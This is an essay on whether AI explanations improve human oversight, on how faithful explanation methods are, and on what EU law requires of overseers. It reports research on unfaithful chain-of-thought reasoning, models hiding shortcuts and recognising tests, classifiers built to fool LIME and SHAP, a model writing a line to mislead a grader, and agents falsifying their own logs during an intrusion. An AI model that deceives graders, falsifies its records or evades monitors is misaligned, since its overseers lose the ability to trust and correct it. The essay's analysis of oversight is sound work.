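In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 per cent with AI support alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations added, on a measure that gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognising harmless lesions. This gain is well above Haag's average, but 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The score does not show whether the improvement came from catching the system's errors or from accepting more of its correct outputs.

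*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* reports that clinicians chose the right antidepressant in 35.7 per cent of cases when they had no recommendation, but in only 26.2 per cent when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation listing the features behind it. Explanations of correct recommendations made no difference.

Limited evidence suggests that explanations can at least make people more doubtful when an AI is wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants identifying genetic syndromes from photographs of faces lost more confidence over a wrong output when they saw which areas of the image had influenced it. But the uncertainty was large, and the paper calls for a study with more participants.

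Doctors may also misjudge how much an explanation influences them. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* describes an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues in which AI recommendations strongly affected what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase the effect. The influence doctors reported did not correlate with the influence the researchers measured. A doctor who later testifies that she hardly looked at the explanation may therefore be wrong, even if she is sincere.

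None of this shows how the same people would behave with a real patient and the possibility of a lawsuit. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. Liability should make a doctor check more carefully than an online participant earning a few dollars, but the doctor is also under time pressure because other patients are waiting.

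### Agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Although the instructions warned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 such defects for which there was a result. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 per cent of cases. They readily noticed defects that made a check fail.

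The experiment did not vary explanations, although participants could ask the agent questions. It does show how strongly a reassuring signal can affect review. People who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and people who missed it spent 5.8. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the code after noticing the problem, so we cannot conclude that those who missed the defect would have caught it with five more minutes.

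Agents often supply a log of their steps, which serves as a kind of explanation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of an agent that operates a computer. It found that people reading a standard log missed small errors with large consequences. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them feel more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Finding errors faster improves productivity, but people who feel more confident may also stop checking sooner.

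### Why the results differ

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. As *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises their work, explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make it easier or more worthwhile to check the advice than to trust it. The Brazil and nodule examples fit this account, because anyone can compare 213 million with 430 million, and the doctor can measure the six-millimetre nodule on the screen. A map of influential regions saves her no work if she has to read the whole scan to judge whether the system's conclusion is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to corroborate.

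People who are skilled at a task catch more AI errors but still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites, wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent for inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57.1 per cent of the silent defects and beginners fixed 16.7 per cent, but experience with AI agents did not help.

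Familiarity with AI may affect which explanations mislead people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong and differed from their choice, participants without experience of AI switched to it 73.3 per cent of the time if it came with a text explanation. Experienced participants switched 36.9 per cent of the time with text but 59.0 per cent with bar charts. A provider that tests its explanations on its own engineers could easily pick a format that works badly for users with less experience of AI, such as nurses.

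How often the system is wrong also matters. In the experiments on car prices and on Theta's answers, between a quarter and a half of the outputs were wrong, and few hospitals would buy a system with that error rate. Rarer errors are harder to stay alert for. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if vigilance fades that fast, laboratory results probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. When nearly all outputs are correct, a small drop in false overrides can also raise overall accuracy even while reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, and a hospital that tracks only accuracy would see an improvement.

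Few of these studies put participants under time pressure. Mishra and colleagues required participants to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry and more when the stakes were high. Many reviewers with legal duties have to make high-stakes decisions in a hurry.

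The remaining difference is whether the reviewer forms a view before seeing the explanation. If she does, the explanation works as an argument for changing her mind, which helps when she is wrong and the system is right. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* looked at radiology reports that lay readers tended to misunderstand at first. When the AI was right about such a report, readers reached the correct answer 88.9 per cent of the time with an explanation and 76.4 per cent without. The people who switched to wrong suggestions because of a text or a bar chart had also chosen first, so committing to an answer offers limited protection.

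### Cheaper aids to review

A hospital that wants its doctors to catch more errors has other options, and some of them require no explainable system.

Doctors could be required to record their own reading of a scan before they see the AI's output. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested similar measures, called cognitive forcing, which make people think before or while they receive the AI's answer. Mishra and colleagues summarise the result as less overreliance but more effort. With scans, that effort could use up the time the system was meant to save.

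Confidence scores are easy to add and could show the doctor which cases need more of her time, but the evidence on them is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on average in 2024. Marusich and colleagues report that, in their own earlier work, people made better decisions when they saw the model's uncertainty along with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. A score can direct attention only if the system's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. A tumour that the system missed with high confidence would go to the bottom of the doctor's list. Marusich and colleagues also describe research in which a permanent warning that the model can err tended to improve people's reliance on it, while other measures reduced overreliance but took longer. Such a warning is similar to telling reviewers the system's error rate, and it is very easy to add.

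Feedback may be more valuable than either. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were told whether their decisions had been right in only ten. When people had explanations but no feedback, human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both, the combination did 0.30 better, though with so few studies the true difference could be zero or negative. Berger and colleagues infer that people need feedback to learn when to trust an explanation. No experiment in the set varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Marusich and colleagues gave participants both explanations and feedback, and the explanations still did not improve accuracy, though 20 trials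 may be too few to learn much.

Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 27.8 per cent of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51.4 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out. Practice may account for part of this improvement. In ordinary work, a doctor might learn of a missed tumour only months later, if at all. A hospital could give her faster feedback by mixing old scans with known diagnoses into her queue and telling her afterwards how she did.

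The hospital could also pay for a second reading. In the numerical example, a five-minute reading by a second doctor who works independently of the first prevents as much harm as explanations that double the productivity of review. The second reading costs $10 per case, so the hospital should pay no more than that for explanations with the same effect. A second AI system would be cheaper, but Mishra and colleagues cite research in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on the first system, whether or not the first system was right. Reviewers would therefore catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs.

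Some less common explanations show doctors similar past cases, or arguments both for and against a diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews experiments with these explanations and finds more consistently positive results than for maps of the image regions that influenced the AI. They may work better because the doctor has to compare alternatives instead of looking at a single justification. But the two most relevant experiments had 10 and 16 participants, and Haag found no reliable difference between types of explanation across the larger literature.

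### When explanations make review more productive

Explanations are most likely to make review more productive when they point to something the reviewer can check faster than she could redo the task, and when she has the skill to recognise what she finds. A measurement, a quoted passage or a link to a source can give her something to check. Regular feedback on whether her decisions were right also helps. Dermatologists with their own view of a lesion come close to meeting these conditions, and their results are among the best.

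Productivity is likely to fall when an explanation is fluent, consistent and hard to verify, because it makes the output more credible without giving people anything to check it against. Theta's consistent explanations of wrong answers and the lists of features that accompanied wrong antidepressant recommendations caused the clearest losses. The typical explanation in these experiments falls between helpful and harmful explanations, and mainly makes people accept more of what the system produces. To find out which kind it has bought, a hospital would have to plant known errors among ordinary cases, with and without explanations, and count how many the doctors catch, how many correct outputs they reject and how long they take. Asking doctors whether they like the explanations would not settle this, since people rated explanations as helpful even where they made no difference to overreliance.

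## Do explanations show what the system did?

An explanation can convince a doctor and still be wrong about how the system reached its output. Suppose most of the training scans from one portable machine showed healthy patients, and the diagnostic system learned to treat the faint border this machine leaves on its images as a sign of health. The system marks a patient's scan as clear because of the border, but the attached explanation cites a 5.5-millimetre nodule, below the usual threshold of six. The doctor measures the nodule, gets 5.5 and accepts the output. If the patient is harmed and sues, the false explanation misleads the court too, because the lawyers argue about whether six millimetres was a reasonable threshold and nobody asks about the machine.

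Medical knowledge would not have exposed the mistake, because the explanation made medical sense. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) notes that people like explanations of image classifiers that highlight the object in the picture, even though the classifier may have relied on the background. Someone has to test an explanation on the system to find out whether it is faithful, and this is much easier for some techniques than for others.

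### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. The two best-known methods are LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the system on each and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Suppose the diagnostic system gives a suspicion score of 5 out of 100 to any nodule under six millimetres and 80 to any larger one. To explain the score of a patient with a 5.5-millimetre nodule, LIME might test sizes between 3.5 and 7.5 millimetres. If all copies count equally, the best straight line through the results rises by about 26 points per millimetre, so size looks decisive. If LIME tests only sizes between 5.1 and 5.9 millimetres, the score is always 5 and size seems to have no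 influence. Both results are correct within their range, but a doctor who sees only one of them does not know which range was chosen.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. It compares the patient with a reference patient, switches the features from one to the other in every possible order, and averages how much each switch changes the score. Here are invented scores for a patient with a large nodule that has a ragged outline:

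| Features taken from the actual patient | Suspicion score |
|---|---|
| None (the reference patient) | 10 |
| Large nodule only | 30 |
| Ragged outline only | 20 |
| Both | 70 |

The large nodule adds 20 points if it is counted first and 50 if it is counted second, so its SHAP value is the average, 35. The outline adds 10 or 40, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the 60-point difference between the two patients.

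A lawyer could easily misread these numbers. If the nodule had been small, the score would have fallen by 50 points, from 70 to 20, not by 35. The result also depends on the reference patient. If that patient has a ragged outline too, size gets all of the remaining 50 points and the outline gets none. In practice SHAP usually averages over many reference patients, but someone still has to choose them.

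Researchers can test an attribution by deleting the features with the highest scores and checking whether the output changes more than when they delete features at random. The result is hard to interpret for images, because a scan with a black square over the nodule doesn't look like a real scan, and the system may be reacting to the square. Another test is to retrain the model on shuffled labels, so that it learns nothing useful, and see whether the explanations change. Chung and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues that did this with saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels. Many of the maps stayed similar, and some resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in any picture and doesn't depend on the model.

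Chung and colleagues added slight noise to an image of a handwritten 3 to make three versions. A small neural network still recognised the digit in each with high confidence, but LIME's explanations differed substantially in which pixels they marked as important. They also trained a model to distinguish benign from malignant tumours on lung scans, with 86 per cent accuracy. Its attention maps, a standard kind of explanation for such models, highlighted the nodules. The maps did not show which part of the nodule the model had used or whether it counted for or against cancer, though a clinician might still find them reassuring. Measures of faithfulness can rank explanation methods against each other, but for a real system nobody has the true explanation to compare their results with.

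### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have reversed the output. A program searches for the smallest such change and finds, for example, that a bank's system would have approved a refused applicant if she had earned $4,000 more a year. Anyone with access to the same version of the system can check this by resubmitting the application with the higher income, which makes counterfactuals easier to verify than any other post-hoc explanation. Courts often ask whether a particular fact made the difference, and a counterfactual explanation helps them answer it.

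However, many different changes would usually have reversed the decision. The system might also have approved the loan if the applicant had paid off $3,000 of debt, or if she had lived two streets away. A bank that mentions only her income gives her a true explanation but hides the role of her address. With images, the smallest change that turns "clear" into "suspicious" may be scattered across pixels and too faint to see. Resubmitting the altered image would confirm the explanation, but the explanation would not help a doctor.

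### Explanations from a party with something to hide

A provider can also design a system to deceive the explanation method. LIME and SHAP test a system on altered inputs, many of which are unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that exploited this by detecting whether an input was a real case or an altered copy. On data about criminal defendants, the classifier applied a rule based only on race to the real cases and a harmless rule based on an unrelated feature to the altered copies. The explanations mostly attributed the decisions to the unrelated feature, because the methods had mainly tested the harmless rule. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

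Few companies would go that far, but they may not need to. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues consider cases where the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposing interests. A developer debugging her own model wants an accurate explanation, but a bank writing to a refused applicant who might sue would prefer one that ends the matter. The bank chooses the method, its settings and the reference cases, and different choices give different explanations of the same decision. Since there is no agreed true explanation, nobody can prove that the bank chose wrongly. In the examples above, an honest user of LIME could report that size was decisive or irrelevant, and an honest user of SHAP could remove the ragged outline from the explanation.

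Bordt and colleagues add that an authority with enough access to check the explanations could test the system directly, and would then hardly need them. This argument is convincing for regulators but less so for applicants, who have no such access. A law could also fix the explanation method and its settings in advance. The bank could then no longer choose a convenient explanation, though the method could still be wrong about the system.

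### Interpretable models

An interpretable model, such as the score sheet for nodules, needs no separate procedure to explain it. The points are the reasons for the total, and a reader can check the total by adding them up.

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models for these decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the reader can't tell which ones.

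An explanation can also name the wrong factors even when it matches the system's outputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin objects that their model handled age badly, and that the scores may depend on age and criminal history instead. The dispute was possible only because the company kept its formula secret.

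Rudin thinks interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, although accuracy is the usual reason for accepting opaque models. When the data come in tables with meaningful columns, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Three short rules using age, sex and the number of past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which has many more inputs.

Her argument is weakest for scans, because their data do not come in meaningful columns. Her group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so that a doctor can see which earlier tumour the system found similar. But in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the similarity such a model computes can differ from what a person sees, and that changes nobody would notice can disrupt the comparison. A hospital could use an opaque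 network to measure the nodule and then assess it with a score sheet. The reviewer could easily check the addition, but she would have to verify the measurement herself.

London (2019) makes a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and he thinks well-tested accuracy should count for more than explanation. The economic model suggests that whether he is right depends on how closely the doctor reviews the output, since explanations make up for very little lost accuracy when the doctor only glances at it. Rudin's case is therefore strongest for decisions such as lending and bail, where the accuracy loss is small or absent and the affected person may want to check the result.

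### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word they produce depends on the words before it, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but it may leave out other things that influenced the answer too.

To test whether a model's explanation shows what it did, researchers often plant a hint. They ask the same question with and without the hint, which might be a note suggesting an answer, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint in the cases where it changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In a hospital, the hint could be a colleague's remark in the file that the nodule is "probably benign". A system that behaved like these models would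 usually leave out the remark, even when it had determined the conclusion, and present that conclusion as its own reading of the evidence.

Written reasoning can be more reliable when a task is too hard to solve without it. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models then had to write down the steps they needed, which made those steps hard to hide. But newer models need to write down less. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

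Training can also make a model's reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google discovered this by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, so anyone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty, discussion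 of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Liability could tempt other providers to penalise it. If courts treat written reasoning as evidence of a defect, a provider can reduce its liability by training the model to write more acceptable reasoning, which is cheaper than correcting the model's decisions.

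### Translating internal activity into text

Some newer tools describe a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. At each step, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model, one to turn an activation into a short description and the other to turn the description back into numbers. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activation, and the trained pair recovers 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations.

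A close reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that every sentence is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also test whether editing a description changes what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the tool's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted the edited text back into numbers and used the difference to adjust the model's activation. The model switched to the new rhyme roughly half the time.

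The tool has found reasons that models did not write down. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum using a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The tool's descriptions of the model's activity suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used macros against instructions and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The descriptions suggested that the line was there to mislead a grader. A court that relied on the script's documentation would have wrongly concluded that the model had used no macros.

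These descriptions are not reliable enough to be evidence by themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they make false claims about the text the model is reading at a substantial rate, and that more training did not reduce this rate. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several neighbouring words. Claims about what the model was "thinking" cannot be checked against the text. The tool also takes a lot of computation, so running it on every word becomes impractical once a transcript is longer than about ten thousand words or word fragments.

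A description may also reflect information in the model that writes it rather than in the model under study. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier tools on questions such as which currency a country uses. Using Llama 3, the better tool answered 64 per cent correctly on average from the activations, and the same model also scored 64 per cent from the original text alone. In further experiments, when the describing model had information that the model under study lacked, its descriptions often included that information. The editing tests are better evidence for the newer tool because they show an effect on the model's behaviour, but they cover only a few cases.

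Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed at a full account of how a model's parts produce its behaviour. Lindsey reports that the team has moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, such a tool could suggest to an expert witness what to look for, such as the border on the scan. The expert could then remove the border, run the system again and see whether the output changes.

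### What a legal requirement would have to specify

Nearly everything described above would satisfy a law that requires only an "explanation". Chung and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users without setting any measurable threshold. They fear that companies will buy off-the-shelf explanation software just to meet the requirement formally.

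A useful requirement would name a faithfulness test for each explanation technique. For counterfactuals, an auditor can resubmit the case with the stated changes and check whether the output changes as predicted. For attributions, the auditor can replace the highest-scoring features with realistic values from other patients and check whether the output changes as the scores imply. For written reasoning, the auditor can plant hints and count how often the model mentions the ones that changed its answer. The auditor should choose the cases, because Slack and colleagues showed that a system can be designed to recognise a test and behave differently. Language models may also recognise tests without being designed to. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found internal signs of this in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model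 never mentioned it. Ordinary past cases are therefore safer to test with than artificial ones. The auditor would have to repeat the test when the provider updates the system or a hospital uses it on a different population.

The provider should also state how often explanations fail the test, both overall and for wrong outputs alone. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, and 50 of its explanations are unfaithful. The overall failure rate is 5 per cent. But if 40 of those 50 explanations belong to wrong outputs, the failure rate for wrong outputs is 40 per cent. These are the cases that a reviewer most needs to catch and that may end in court. Measuring this rate takes many known errors. If an auditor checked 100 wrong outputs and found every explanation faithful, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent.

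The last element is a log from which an expert can reconstruct the decision. It should contain the exact input, the version and settings of the system, any documents the system retrieved, the output, the explanation the reviewer saw and what she did with it. A log doesn't explain anything by itself, but it lets the patient's expert rerun the case years later with any one fact changed, even one that nobody thought important at the time. The log therefore depends less on the provider's choice of explanation than any of the techniques above.

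An incident in July 2026 shows that logs can be unreliable. AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that outside investigators had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. The agents had looked for ways to alter these records, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators also could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it.

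The system should therefore have no means of editing its own log, and someone must keep the old version of the model for as long as victims can sue. If the hospital uses the system over the internet, only the provider can keep that version. Even with the old version, one rerun may not be enough. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the model's answer depended on small details of the prompt and of the numerical computation, and they could not reproduce the result through the public version of the same model. An expert would have to run the case many times and report how often the model produced the original output.

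## What does the law on automated decisions require of overseers?

Two EU laws connect explanations with human oversight. The AI Act of 2024 requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to make oversight possible. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 protects people from certain decisions made entirely by machines and lets them ask how the machine reached its result. Regulators can fine companies that break these rules, and a breach may matter when a court decides whether a deployer was negligent.

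### What providers and deployers must do

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, or if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I. The uses in Annex III include hiring, education and, according to the National Law Review, credit assessment, so a bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk. The diagnostic system almost certainly falls under Annex I.

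Article 13, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate. When appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for particular groups, so a hospital could learn that the diagnostic system does worse on young women. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the Act does not clearly require a system to explain each output. A provider could argue that a confidence score and good instructions are enough for a doctor to interpret the word "clear".

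Article 14 concerns the person who oversees the system. The provider must deliver the system in a way that enables this person, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
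- stop the system safely.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The article specifies how much review is required only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. The article does not require a second doctor to review a medical scan, even though a missed tumour may do more harm than a mistaken match.

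Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that allows its doctor twenty seconds per scan probably breaks the oversight requirement, but the Act sets no minimum time. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The patient in the example starts treatment eight months late. By then the hospital could lawfully have deleted the log, unless another law, such as one on medical records, required it to keep it longer.

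### When the duties apply

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities as the reasons.

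Many older systems will be exempt even then. If a system reached the market before the date that applies to it, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, a single unit sold before that date exempts every later unit of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppose the company sells its first diagnostic system in July 2028. In 2035 it could still be selling the same model to private hospitals without meeting Articles 13 and 14. If it then added an explanation to each output, and this counted as a significant change, it would have to comply with all the high-risk rules. The transitional rule may therefore deter companies from making the kind of improvement that Article 13 should encourage.

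The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to help staff develop it, but need not guarantee any particular level. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission may also limit Articles 13 and 14 where existing product law protects people at least as well.

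### A right to an explanation from the deployer

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that these effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a human really made with the system's help, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mostly leave out. The consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 gives the cancer patient no right to an explanation, because Annex III does not list ordinary diagnosis.

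It is not clear when people can start using this right. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), an Austrian government guide, gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also seems to be worded broadly enough to cover Article 86. A company that receives a request today could use either argument to refuse it.

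According to an article from the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains a similar right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

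A company might hope to avoid these rules by having an employee sign the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

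The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew strongly on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not have given her one, because lenders generally don't have the information. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the applicant never invokes it, so scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it.

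The ruling does not define "strongly". Suppose a bank's loan officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. That rate doesn't show whether they accept whatever the agency sends them or examine each file and find that the agency is nearly always right. The EDPS asks instead whether the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, which is a better question but much harder to answer. If courts looked only at the rate, a bank could try to escape Article 22 by telling its officers to approve a few low-scoring applicants at random, which would add false overrides without improving oversight.

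### What a meaningful explanation contains

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the leading case on what this means, an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

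In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so. The customer sued again, and the new court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. It also included scores that the same calculation had produced over a year, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

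In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the customer has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, could be enough.

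The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring faithful explanations. If the agency had given the phone company a worse result than it gave the customer, it had to explain the difference. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, so a customer may receive an explanation without the means to verify it. A true counterfactual can also mention only some of the relevant factors.

Companies often refuse to explain by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that wants to protect a secret or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An authority can check an explanation this way even when the customer cannot. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.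 But the process may take a long time. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the CJEU's, and few people would pursue a case that long over €10 a month.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €20,000 loan. A credit agency's system gives her 44 points out of 100, the bank requires 50, and a loan officer refuses the application. The agency deducted 9 points for two unpaid phone bills that belong to a previous tenant at her address.

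To oversee the score properly, the officer must know what 44 points mean, how often such scores are wrong and whether they are less reliable for some groups, such as recent immigrants. She also needs the authority to approve the loan despite the score. Articles 13, 14 and 26 should eventually give her these things if the bank runs the system itself. But a manual only describes the system in general, so she could not learn from it that someone else's phone bills lowered this score. To find that out, she needs a local explanation and time to compare it with the applicant's file.

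If the bank only buys scores, it may not be a deployer under the AI Act, which defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority. Here the agency runs the system, so it could be both provider and deployer. The Act's information duties would then do little to inform the loan officer.

The applicant has several rights, but no single company has to answer all her questions:

| What the applicant wants | Legal basis | Who must answer |
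|---|---|---|
| A copy of her data | GDPR, Article 15 | The agency and the bank, each for the data it holds |
| The reasons for her 44 points | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The agency, if the bank draws strongly on the score |
| A person who hears her objections to the score | GDPR, Article 22(3) | The agency, on the same condition |
| The part the score played in the refusal | AI Act, Article 86 | The bank, if it is a deployer |

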